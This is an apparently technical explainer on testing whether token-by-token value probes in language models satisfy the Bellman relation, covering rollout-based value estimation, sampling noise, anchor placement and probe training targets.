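# Testing temporal-difference consistency of token-by-token value probes in language models

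## What it means for success predictions to behave like a value function

A value probe is a small predictor that estimates, partway through a language model's answer, how likely the finished answer is to be correct. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at every token each layer of the network computes a vector called the hidden state. Researchers build a probe by freezing the model, collecting its hidden states on many problems, and fitting a simple function that predicts success or failure from those states. Applying the probe at each token of an answer gives a curve of the predicted chance of success.

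In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to improve a system's choices, value is the reward expected from a given point onwards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a half-written answer is its chance of ending up correct, so a probe that predicts success seems to estimate value. But values must also satisfy the Bellman relation, a strict rule about how they change from one step to the next, and a probe can predict success accurately without satisfying it. A test of temporal-difference consistency checks whether the probe's predictions follow this rule.

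In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a linear probe could predict success after only a few tokens of reasoning. After eight tokens, the best baseline without hidden states had an AUC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe's. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

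A probe's AUROC and calibration reveal little about how its predictions change during an answer. Suppose a probe only separates easy questions from hard ones, outputting 0.9 at every token of an answer to an easy question and 0.2 at every token of an answer to a hard one. Its AUROC over thousands of answers could be excellent. It could even be perfectly calibrated, so that nine in ten of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. But its prediction would stay the same whenever the model made a mistake partway through an answer.

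Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that a good average score does not guarantee that a probe's predicted value will fall in the right place. On two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their probe for final correctness was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.81. They also tested several other probes on a harder task, finding the step at which a wrong answer became unrecoverable, defined as the step from which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 0.1. No single probe did better than guessing a fixed fraction of the way through the answer, and neither did picking the step with the largest drop in a probe's predicted value. That baseline is stronger than it sounds, because the unrecoverable step tends to come late (the median is 70 to 75 percent of the way through) and the reference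 steps are noisy. The experiment also did not test the Bellman relation itself.

### Text generation as a decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard description of text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prefix (the prompt plus all tokens generated so far), and the action is the next token. The policy, which chooses that token, is the language model together with its sampling settings. Every intermediate step earns a reward of 0. At the end, a checker compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

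In text generation, unlike in board games or robotics, the environment adds no randomness. Appending a token to a prefix gives exactly one new prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A prefix's value is defined only for a particular way of sampling tokens. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, changes the policy and therefore the value of every prefix. If the model always takes its most likely token, the prompt alone determines the whole answer, so the value is 0 or 1 from the start and never changes, however many mistakes the text contains.

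The value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the probability that a continuation sampled from the policy at s ends in a correct answer. Researchers can't read V(s) directly off the model, but they can estimate it by sampling many continuations and calculating the fraction that are correct. Probes are usually trained on a target that takes less compute to obtain, the final outcome of the answer (0 or 1), which is used at every prefix. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor under this training outputs the average outcome given the hidden states it receives. That average equals V(s) if the hidden states keep everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome, and whether they do is an empirical question.

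Some training methods produce their own value predictor. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for example, trains a critic alongside the policy. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), the critic often starts as a copy of the policy, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by a value head that outputs a single number. Training pushes the critic's output at each prefix towards the reward that the answer eventually earned. PPO uses these outputs to estimate whether each token was better or worse than expected, and makes the better ones more likely.

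Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If five of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.625, and each correct answer gets a score of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. Dividing by the standard deviation biases the advantage estimate, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes. The group average estimates the value of the prompt alone, and GRPO has no value estimate for any later prefix.

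Critic-free methods have become the default, according to Yang and colleagues, because a critic is typically a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory that training needs, and because sampling several answers per prompt takes little compute. A model tuned with GRPO therefore leaves training with no value head to test, and anyone who wants token-by-token values has to fit a probe afterwards. One hybrid method, in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), fits a lightweight probe to the policy's internal states and uses it during training in place of a separate critic, but the probe's target is again the value of the prompt and not of each prefix.

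### The Bellman relation when reward comes only at the end

Take a prefix s, let a be a possible next token, and write sa for the prefix with that token appended. The chance of success at s must equal the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by how often the policy produces it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · V(sa)

This is the law of total probability and nothing more. The general Bellman relation says that the value now equals the expected reward plus the value one step later, with the later value multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

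V(s) = E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]

For text, s′ is always sa, the reward r is zero until the end, and γ is normally 1, so the general form reduces to the first line. A complete answer has no next token to average over, so its value is its reward, 0 or 1.

A sequence with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), a paper on choosing tokens at generation time, uses the usual example of a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round, given everything so far, equal the current holdings. Likewise, a forecaster who says 60 percent today but fully expects to say 70 percent tomorrow should say 70 percent today. The property also holds over longer stretches, from one sentence or reasoning step to the next, because averaging the averages from each step gives the average over the whole stretch. This requires that the text so far determine whether a stretch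 has ended.

Predictions may break the rule, and two quantities measure by how much. Let V̂(s) be the predicted value. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, belongs to one sampled step:

δ = r + γ · V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

On the last step there is no next prediction, so δ is the reward minus the last prediction. The Bellman error at a prefix is the average of δ over the tokens the policy might produce next. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) defines the TD error and the Bellman error with the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference, and notes that the two are equal when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. In text the environment is already deterministic, so any difference between the two errors at the same prefix comes from random token sampling.

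The true value function has zero Bellman error at every prefix, but its individual TD errors can be large. A TD error therefore counts against a predictor only if it could have been foreseen, however large it is. The Doob decomposition, a theorem in *Martingale Foresight Sampling*, makes this exact. It states that any sequence of predictions with finite means can be split in only one way into a martingale and a predictable drift. For undiscounted predictions of success, the drift added at each step is the Bellman error at that prefix. Computing it exactly would require running the probe after every token in the vocabulary, which Yang and colleagues put at about 32,000 to 150,000 tokens, so testers sample steps and average their TD errors instead.

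Without a discount, the TD errors along one answer sum to the final reward minus the first prediction, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. If a probe starts at 0.6, its errors sum to +0.4 when the answer is correct and −0.6 when it is wrong, whatever it predicted in between. The sum therefore can't be used to tell whether the probe's predictions changed at the right moments.

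### One prefix and three possible next steps

Suppose a model is halfway through a problem and the prefix has value 0.6. In its next reasoning step, the model may find the substitution needed to solve the problem (a key step), write something that doesn't change its chance of success (a neutral step), or make an error.

| Next step | Probability | Value afterwards | TD error | Probability × TD error |
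|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key step | 0.3 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.105 |
| Neutral step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.525 | −0.105 |

The average value afterwards is 0.285 + 0.3 + 0.015 = 0.6, the same as before, so the Bellman error is zero even though half of all continuations involve a jump. The jump down is larger than the jump up because it is rarer.

Suppose a probe responds to progress but misses mistakes. It predicts 0.6 before the step, then 0.95 after a key step and 0.6 in the other two cases. Its average next prediction is 0.705, so its Bellman error is +0.105. Before the model writes another word, we can already expect the prediction to rise on average. A probe that stays at 0.6 on all three branches has a Bellman error of zero here, so the jumps need a separate test.

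Real answers contain steps like these. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated values by sampling continuations. The estimated value fell by 0.992 when a model went from a correct line of trigonometry to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution, and rose by 0.430 after a correct counting step in another answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the change across each step on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps were neutral, barely altering the chance of success.

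Reinforcement learning would ideally also use these changes to assign credit. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point, and Wang and colleagues show that, with reward only at the end and no discount, the true advantage equals the change in value. The key step should therefore receive +0.35 and the error −0.525. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so when a model recovers from the error in the table, as it does in 7.5 percent of continuations, the error receives the same positive score as the correct steps.

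The same paper also interprets a jump as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after a step equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the step's frequency among answers that end up correct to its frequency among those that end up wrong. In the example, 47.5 percent of the eventually correct answers pass through the key step, compared with 3.75 percent of the wrong ones. The ratio is about 12.7, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 19, which is a probability of 0.95.

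Sorting answers by outcome therefore breaks the martingale property, because it uses information from the future. After the step, the average value is about 0.75 among answers that will turn out correct and about 0.37 among those that will turn out wrong. Even the true value function drifts up in the first group and down in the second, so a plot in which a probe's curves for right and wrong answers steadily diverge cannot show whether the probe is consistent.

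### What a discount factor changes

When γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the further away it is. If n tokens remain, the value is the expectation of γⁿ times the final reward, so it depends on both the chance of success and the length of the remaining text.

Two prefixes that each have a 0.6 chance of success, one with 100 tokens to go and the other with 1,000, have discounted values of 0.54 and 0.22 at γ = 0.999. If the model continues from the second prefix and its chance of success stays at 0.6, the value still rises from 0.22 towards 0.6 as the end approaches, even though the model has made no progress on the problem. The average next value is V(s) divided by γ, which is slightly more than V(s), so the sequence of values is no longer a martingale. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this built-in difference between the values of successive steps among the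 drawbacks of discounting.

Some researchers deliberately discount rewards during training. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GRPO with a discounted reward cut the average answer length on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by 22 percent for one Qwen2.5 model and 13 percent for a Llama 3 model, with no significant change in accuracy. The discount affects which policy the model learns, but the trained policy still has an undiscounted value that a probe can be trained to predict.

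If a probe was trained with a discount, the test has to use the same discount. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a value probe by minimizing squared TD errors with γ = 0.99999 on answers of up to 16,000 tokens. This discount hardly matters over a 1,000-token answer. Over 16,000 tokens, however, a certain success has a value of only 0.85 at the start, so even perfect predictions would rise by 15 percentage points by the end. A tester who applied the undiscounted formula would mistake this rise for an error in the probe.

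### From dopamine to probes

TD errors date from a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton, who proposed correcting each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. They later became a model of dopamine signals in the brain: dopamine neurons appear to encode the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and experiments in several species support the link. That comparison prompted some of the work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for TD errors inside models that played simple reward games in their prompts, by splitting the hidden states into sparse components and correlating those with the TD errors of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. The rewards came from the games, not from whether an answer was correct. Xu and colleagues applied the idea to mathematical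 reasoning. They call the hidden-state coordinates that best predict success "value neurons" and those that best predict changes in it "dopamine neurons", and they present both names as analogies. A coordinate can predict a TD error without the model using it to learn anything, and one can check the predictions for consistency without settling what the brain and the network have in common.

The check starts with reference values estimated from sampled continuations, because without them we can't tell where the true value jumped. The next step is to train the probe, preferably with an objective that does not itself push successive predictions together, since passing the tests would otherwise partly reflect the training. The first test is whether predicted changes average to zero over the tokens the policy might produce, with the final outcome included. The second is whether the predictions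 move by the right amount and in the right direction where the reference values jump, at errors and key steps. It makes sense to compare models only after these steps, using the same tests for PPO's value heads and the probes on GRPO-tuned models, and judging each against the values of its own policy.

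## Estimating the true value of a prefix by sampling continuations

To estimate the value of a prefix, take a response that the policy has already generated and cut it at a chosen position, called an anchor. Feed the prompt and the tokens up to the anchor back to the same model, sample K continuations independently, grade each final answer as 0 or 1, and take the share that are correct:

V̂(s) = (correct continuations from s) / K

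This share is the rollout value of the prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that language is unusually convenient for this because re-feeding the text restores the state exactly, whereas most reinforcement-learning environments can only restart from the beginning. The estimate is unbiased for any K, meaning that its average over repeated draws is V(s). The count should exclude the original response, because its outcome would enter the estimate at every anchor and correlate the errors across anchors.

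### Where to cut

The finest-grained option is to sample continuations after every token. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 after each one to find exactly where a solution started to fail. Most researchers use larger units. *Thought Anchors* (2025) cuts at every sentence. Kazemnejad and colleagues cut MATH solutions at newlines and punctuation, avoiding splits inside formulas, while Subhnil and colleagues split at blank lines and merged the pieces until each had at least 400 tokens. Larger units require less sampling, but if a mistake and its correction fall within the same unit, their effects on the value can cancel out.

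Wang and colleagues instead placed nine anchors at 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of each response's length, so that short and long responses can share one plot. But the position of the 10 percent mark is unknown until the response has ended. Suppose every response starts at value 0.5 and token 80 settles the outcome. Correct responses end at token 200, and incorrect ones end at token 1,000. At the 10 percent anchor, the correct responses are at token 20 with value 0.5 and the incorrect ones are at token 100 with value 0, for an average of 0.25. At the 50 percent anchor, the values are 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The average doubles even though the true value function obeys the Bellman relation at every token.

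Fractional anchors are fine for comparing a probe's change with the change in the rollout estimate over the same stretch. But testing whether changes average to zero requires anchors that depend only on the text so far, such as every 200th token or every blank line.

### Which continuations to count

The continuations must come from the policy whose values we want, with the same temperature and the same truncation (for example top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens). *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) samples 16 continuations per prefix with the same decoding settings as the original response.

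The length limit is easier to get wrong. Each continuation should be capped at the original token budget minus the length of the prefix. Subhnil and colleagues generated their responses with a budget of 16,000 tokens but capped each continuation at 4,096. A continuation that needs 6,000 more tokens then fails automatically. This happens more often from early prefixes than from late ones, so the measured values start too low and drift upwards.

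Their counts also mix two policies. Each set of K continuations contains one greedy continuation, in which the model always takes its most likely token, and K − 1 samples at temperature 0.7. If G is the greedy result (0 or 1) and p is the success rate at temperature 0.7, the expected share of successes is [G + (K − 1)p] / K. With K = 8 and p = 0.5, that is 0.56 if the greedy continuation succeeds and 0.44 if it fails. If the greedy result differs between two anchors, the estimate therefore changes by 0.125 even when p stays the same. Raising K from 8 to 16 also shifts the estimate, even if nothing else changes.

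Graders make mistakes too. In the same dataset, the grader marked some correct answers wrong because they said "true" where the reference said "yes". Correcting these labels changed each failure type's share by at most 0.6 percentage points. Consistent grading errors are less harmful to a consistency test than using one grader for the probe's training labels and another for the continuations. A grader that errs consistently defines a slightly different reward, and the values for that reward still satisfy the Bellman relation.

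A continuation can also reach the right answer through an invalid argument. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes responses whose value stayed near zero until the very end and then rose sharply, and links nearly all of these late spikes to guessing. On AIME 2024, a high-school competition, 20 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct responses had late spikes, and none of Qwen3-32B's did. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, a late spike is a real change in value, and a good probe should predict it. But it isn't a key step in the reasoning, so anyone collecting key steps has to read the text around the jump.

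### How much noise remains

Each continuation is a coin flip with probability V(s), so the standard error of a rollout value is √(V(1 − V)/K). For the change between two anchors with separate continuations, the variances add:

SE = √( V₁(1 − V₁)/K + V₂(1 − V₂)/K )

Near a value of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated change in value between two prefixes is about 0.25 with 8 continuations per prefix, 0.063 with 128 and 0.044 with 256. The table shows how often the estimated change has the right sign, using a normal approximation and counting a tie as half right.

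| True change near 0.5 | K = 8 | K = 128 | K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 79% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 8 continuations, the estimated change in value has the wrong sign about a fifth of the time, even when the true change is 20 percentage points. 256 continuations are still too few to tell reliably whether a step raised or lowered the value by 2 points.

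The noise shrinks as values approach 0 or 1, which is one reason rollout values tend to become more accurate late in a response. But the formula is misleading at the extremes. If all 8 continuations fail, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true value could easily be 0.1, since a prefix with that value produces eight failures in a row 43 percent of the time. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Qwen3-4B, 28 of 76 prefixes with no success in 8 continuations had at least one success by the 64th.

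### The ceiling on sign agreement

A common way to score a probe is to count how often its predicted change has the same sign as the change estimated from rollouts. Even a perfect predictor can't be expected to score 100 percent, because sampling noise sometimes gives the rollout estimate the wrong sign. If half the true changes are 0.02 and half are 0.10, all near a value of 0.5, a perfect predictor would agree with an estimate from 128 samples per prefix about 79 percent of the time.

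Errors in the reference also pull an imperfect predictor's score towards 50 percent. Let a be the share of signs the predictor gets right and c the share the reference gets right. If their errors are independent and the changes are of similar size, the observed agreement is ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). For example, a predictor that is right 60 percent of the time scores only 56 percent against a reference that is right 79 percent of the time.

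You can estimate the ceiling by drawing a second, independent set of continuations at every anchor and checking how often the two sets agree. If they agree on a share r of the signs, the ceiling is between r and (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. For example, if they agree on 70 percent of the signs, the ceiling is between 70 and 82 percent. Without the ceiling, an agreement score of 55 percent is hard to interpret, because either the predictor or the reference could be poor.

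To handle the noise, Wang and colleagues compute sign agreement only on intervals whose signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold. They define this ratio as the absolute rollout change divided by its estimated standard error. A threshold of 0 removes only exact ties, while a threshold of 1 kept between 32 and 48 percent of the intervals, depending on the checkpoint and the training method.

The stricter filter helps. At K = 128, a true change of 0.05 near 0.5 passes it 46 percent of the time, and the estimated sign is then right 92 percent of the time instead of 79. But an interval with no true change also passes about 32 percent of the time, with a random sign, so the ceiling remains below 100 percent. The filter also exaggerates small changes, because a true change of 0.02 passes only if its estimate is at least 0.06.

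The filter also changes which steps enter the comparison. Near a success rate of 0.5, two anchors must differ by about 8 successes out of 128 to pass, but near zero, a change from 0 successes to 2 is enough. When each method generates its own responses, the filter also selects different intervals for each method. At the last checkpoint, it kept 1,339 of 4,096 intervals for standard PPO and 1,830 for the modified version. Wang and colleagues remove this difference in an additional comparison by scoring both critics on the same responses.

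### Neighbouring changes share an estimate

Suppose the true value stays at 0.5 across three anchors, but the estimate at the middle one is too high by chance. The first change then looks positive and the second negative. A reader of the curve would wrongly think that the model had found something useful and then made a mistake.

Two neighbouring changes share the middle estimate, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. When the true value is flat and the noise is equal at each anchor, the correlation between neighbouring changes is −0.5, and two-thirds of neighbouring pairs have opposite signs. Without the shared estimate, half would. A study that counts reversals in rollout curves will therefore find many apparent errors and recoveries even when none occurred.

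The same mechanism creates a false relation between a value and its next change. A lucky estimate is both a high current value and the starting point for a likely fall. With true values, regressing the next change on the current value should give a slope of zero. With rollout values, the slope is

−(noise variance) / (variance of true values + noise variance)

If true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope is about −0.40 at K = 8 and −0.04 at K = 128. Even the true value function would therefore appear to fail the consistency test badly with 8 continuations per anchor.

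The remedy is to split the continuations at each anchor into two independent sets, A and B, use A for the current value and B for the change that follows, then swap their roles and average the two results. For counting reversals, the first change comes from A and the second from B. Splitting 256 continuations into two sets of 128 requires no extra sampling, but each half is noisier. Resampling whole responses when computing confidence intervals, as Wang and colleagues do, accounts for the dependence between neighbouring intervals but can't remove the bias in the slope.

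Independent sets of continuations are just as important after a search for large changes in value. Ko and colleagues flag a token if the value drops by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. If the true value stayed at 0.5, roughly one token in 300 would be flagged by chance, and a solution can contain 300 tokens. To measure how much harm the flagged tokens did, Ko and colleagues drew new continuations from just before and just after the first flagged token in each wrong response, so a drop that was only due to chance would disappear in the new sample.

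### Most steps change very little

Most steps in the MATH solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined were neutral. The intervals that Wang and colleagues studied look similar, though each covers a tenth of a response. Between 27 and 53 percent of them had exactly the same rollout value at both ends. Two sets of 128 continuations would tie only about 5 percent of the time when the true value is near 0.5, so most of these ties must come from prefixes where nearly all continuations succeed or nearly all fail.

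Large changes occur in a minority of places. Across seven models and three mathematics benchmarks, Ko and colleagues found at least one flagged drop in 358 of 1,610 responses (22 percent). Bachmann and colleagues looked only at correct responses to AIME 2024 problems that the model didn't always solve, and found sharp rises in 36 to 62 percent of them, depending on the model. They conclude that a few key steps account for most of the difficulty. Rises should be more common in that sample than in general, because every response in it ends correctly.

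Sample size therefore has to be planned around the number of jumps, because the thousands of tokens without a jump don't narrow the confidence interval for a probe's detection rate. At the rate Ko and colleagues observed, 500 responses would include about 110 with a large drop. If a probe detected half of those, the 95 percent confidence interval would be 50 percent plus or minus about 9 percentage points.

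Choosing moderately hard problems yields more useful data. Lee and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved in 25 to 75 percent of attempts, since the value can hardly change during a problem that the model always or never solves. The attempts used to select problems shouldn't also serve as data, because a problem may look moderately hard by chance after only a few attempts.

For a fixed total number of continuations, we can sample more responses or more continuations per prefix. When we average over many changes, noise in the individual estimates mostly cancels. Suppose the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 near a value of 0.5, and we measure one per response. Using 8 continuations per prefix on 16 times as many responses gives an average with about a third of the variance we would get from 128 per prefix. This is also why Kazemnejad and colleagues could train with only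 9 continuations per step. Determining the sign of an individual change or locating an individual jump still requires many continuations per prefix.

### What it costs

Published budgets vary by a factor of more than 60.

| Study | Prefixes evaluated | Continuations per prefix | Standard error of a change near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues (reference values) | every reasoning step | 256 | 0.044 |
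| Wang and colleagues | nine fractions of the length | 128 | 0.063 |
| Bachmann and colleagues | successive points in the response | 128 | 0.063 |
| *Thought Anchors* | every sentence | 100 | 0.071 |
| Ko and colleagues | every token | 64 | 0.088 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | steps 0, 1 and 2, then every second step | 4 to 16 | 0.35 to 0.18 |
| Lee and colleagues | selected positions | 8 | 0.25 |

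Sampling so few continuations made sense for the questions those researchers asked, such as whether a wrong answer was still recoverable or how much a hint helped on average. But the resulting estimates are too noisy to serve as a reference for changes in value at individual steps.

Sampling 128 continuations from each of nine evenly spaced anchors in 500 responses of 2,000 tokens would cost roughly $140. The 576,000 continuations would average about 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 576 million tokens. Lee and colleagues measured a generation speed of 4,056 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B on one H200 GPU, which they priced at $3.49 an hour. At that speed, the job would take about 39 GPU-hours. Using two independent sets of 128 continuations would double the cost, and using responses of 8,000 tokens would quadruple it, or more if generation slows down on long texts.

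Evaluating every token takes far more compute, because doubling a response's length doubles both the number of anchors and the average amount of text left to generate from each. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours on older A100s for their 1,610 responses. At the same rate, 500 responses would take more than 1,250 GPU-hours.

### Cheaper schemes

Sampling can stop early to save computation once a response is very unlikely to succeed. Ko and colleagues stopped when the rollout value had been zero for 20 tokens in a row, which means 1,280 failed continuations. If the true value was roughly constant over those tokens, it was almost certainly below 0.0025. Because the true value is a martingale that can't go below zero, its chance of ever rising from there to 0.5 is at most 0.5 percent, so the rule rarely misses a large recovery.

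Another option is to sample more continuations from the prefixes where they are most useful. Subhnil and colleagues first evaluated each wrong response with 8 continuations per prefix, then re-evaluated some prefixes with 16, many of them close to the step where the response became unrecoverable. More than 80 percent of prefixes did not need the second round. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses similar adaptive sampling to produce training labels for models that grade reasoning steps. If prefixes are chosen for the second round based on their first-round results, their final estimates should use only the new continuations. Otherwise, any chance error that led to a prefix being chosen will remain in its estimated value.

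The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, a binary search for tokens that sharply change the chance of success. The search compares the values at the two ends of a stretch of tokens, splits the stretch if they differ enough, and repeats on each half. It is guaranteed to find every such token only if the value moves nearly steadily in one direction. If the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.6, the two ends match, so the search doesn't split the stretch and misses both changes. This is a serious limitation because Bachmann and colleagues found steadily rising values in only 15 to 45 percent of correct responses.

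When Subhnil and colleagues replayed a search of this type on stored rollout values, it came within two steps of the reference location in 80.4 percent of cases while reading only 6.6 prefixes per response. The same stored values defined the reference locations, so this result shows how efficient the search is but not whether those locations were right. Bisection is a good way to collect candidate jumps, but it can't be used to estimate how common jumps are or to test whether changes average to zero, because it picks its anchors based on later values.

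A smaller model could also write the continuations. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) fine-tunes one for this purpose and corrects for the mismatch with importance weights. Each continuation's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the smaller one. The paper uses the resulting scores mainly to rank candidate steps from the same prefix, for which rough estimates are enough. The weights become unstable over long continuations. If the log-ratio between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token and the tokens are independent, a typical weight is off by a factor of more than 20 after 1,000 tokens. Without the weights, the samples estimate the smaller model's values, which a probe on the original model need not match.

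## Training a value probe without deciding the result in advance

A value probe takes less compute than rollouts, but some ordinary training choices make its predictions drift and others make them smooth, regardless of what the hidden states contain. A consistency test would then mostly measure the effects of those choices.

### What the probe reads

The choice of layer for a probe often matters little. Subhnil and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of their two Qwen3 models and compared how well the probes predicted success from hidden states in the middle of a response. They chose the middle because early hidden states partly reflect the problem's difficulty, and the last ones partly reflect the answer the model has settled on. AUROC peaked at layer 23 in both models (0.73 and 0.71), but most neighbouring layers scored about the same.

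In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) picked the layer using only the training data and then scored the probe on held-out problems. Over 50 random splits, this procedure picked layer 30 sixteen times and layer 29 thirteen times. It is suitable here as long as the layer is chosen for its prediction accuracy. Trying every layer and keeping the one with the least drift would bias the consistency test toward a pass.

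A probe can read the current token's hidden state alone, or the states of all tokens so far. The current state draws on the whole prefix through attention, but it may lack information that earlier states contained. For example, in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found that a probe on the last four tokens' states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849 four tokens into a response, but only about 0.55 after 32 tokens. Bulut concludes that the early states carry information about the problem, including its difficulty, which fades as the model writes.

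Even an ideally trained probe drifts when the current state loses information that earlier states held. Suppose a probe predicts 0.9 for an easy problem and 0.3 for a hard one at token 4. By token 32, the state no longer distinguishes the two problems, so the probe predicts 0.6 for both. Each prediction is the best available from the current state, but the change is predictable from the earlier prediction. A probe that reads the whole history avoids this because it keeps all its earlier inputs. The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues, a four-layer transformer with about 16 million parameters, reads the whole history.

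The probe must not read later text, however. The same researchers' probes for rollout values attend in both directions, so the output at an early step also depends on what the model wrote afterwards. That is acceptable when searching a finished response for the step where it failed, but a consistency test needs predictions made from the prefix alone. Each stored state must also be matched to the right step. Because of a padding error, the state they stored for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the responses, and a lag like that would make every jump appear late.

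It makes sense to start with a linear probe and add layers only if they reduce the loss on held-out problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, searched over small neural networks and found that many of the best probes were linear. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got mixed results on GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning effort. A two-layer network was better than a linear probe at predicting whether a majority vote would be right (AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64), but worse at predicting the model's success rate on competition problems (rank correlation with the true rates of 0.11 against 0.40).

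All responses to a problem, and all continuations sampled from them, should go together in either the training data or the test data. When Subhnil and colleagues split by response instead, 97.6 percent of the validation responses shared a problem with a training response. The AUROC hardly changed (0.82 instead of 0.81), so it didn't reveal this overlap. But in the 4B model, the measured difference between the probe's miss rates for two kinds of failure more than doubled, from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

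### Three training targets

Let p(s) be the probe's prediction at prefix s, and let Y be the outcome of the response, 1 or 0. The cheapest method copies Y to every token and minimises the log loss, averaged over all N positions in the training data:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ Y log p(s) + (1 − Y) log(1 − p(s)) ]

Subhnil and colleagues give a short proof of what the ideal probe estimates. Take all positions that give the probe the same hidden states, and let q be the share of them that lead to success. If the probe predicts p, the average loss over these positions is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. The prediction for each input can be set independently, so the ideal probe outputs the corresponding q for every input. This q is the average value of the prefixes that produce those hidden states. Squared error has the same ideal solution, and in their experiments it gave nearly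 the same AUROC.

The second target is the rollout value v, estimated from K continuations. The loss has the same form, with v in place of Y and each prefix weighted by K:

L = Σ K [ −v log p(s) − (1 − v) log(1 − p(s)) ] / Σ K

If the continuations come from the right policy, the ideal solution is still the average value given the hidden states, but the target has 1/K of the variance.

Less noise has not guaranteed accurate probes. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the rollout values of wrong responses that had been recoverable at the start. Its mean absolute error per step was 0.123 on the 4B model, worse than the 0.104 from predicting zero everywhere. But predicting the median minimizes absolute error, and most of these values are probably close to zero. If three-quarters of prefixes have value 0 and the rest have value 0.4, predicting zero gives an error of 0.10, while predicting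 the correct average of 0.1 gives 0.15. Squared error or log loss would be a fairer measure of a value probe.

Mixing the two targets can introduce bias. Another of their probes used the final label for correct responses and rollout values for wrong ones. At a prefix with value 0.6, the target is 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0.6 in the other 40 percent, which averages 0.84. They weighted each rollout value 8 or 16 times as heavily as a final label, so with 8 continuations the weighted average would be about 0.66, still too high. They built this probe to compare kinds of failure, where this bias matters less.

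The third method, TD bootstrapping, uses the probe's own later predictions as targets. Working backwards from the end of a response, the target at each prefix is

G(s) = (1 − λ) · p(s′) + λ · G(s′)

where s′ is the next prefix, λ is between 0 and 1, and the target at the end is Y. At λ = 0, the target is simply the next prediction. At λ = 1, it is the final label, as *Le Critique* (2026) points out. The update treats p(s′) as a fixed number and changes only p(s). *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026), a robotics paper, shows that the predictions settle at the true chance of success for any λ, given unlimited data. A probe too simple to represent the true values can settle on different predictions for different λ.

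| Target | Variance at a prefix with value 0.6 | Does the loss link neighbouring predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | 0.24 | no |
| Rollout value, K = 8 | 0.03 | no |
| Next prediction, once accurate | 0.09 in the three-branch example | yes |

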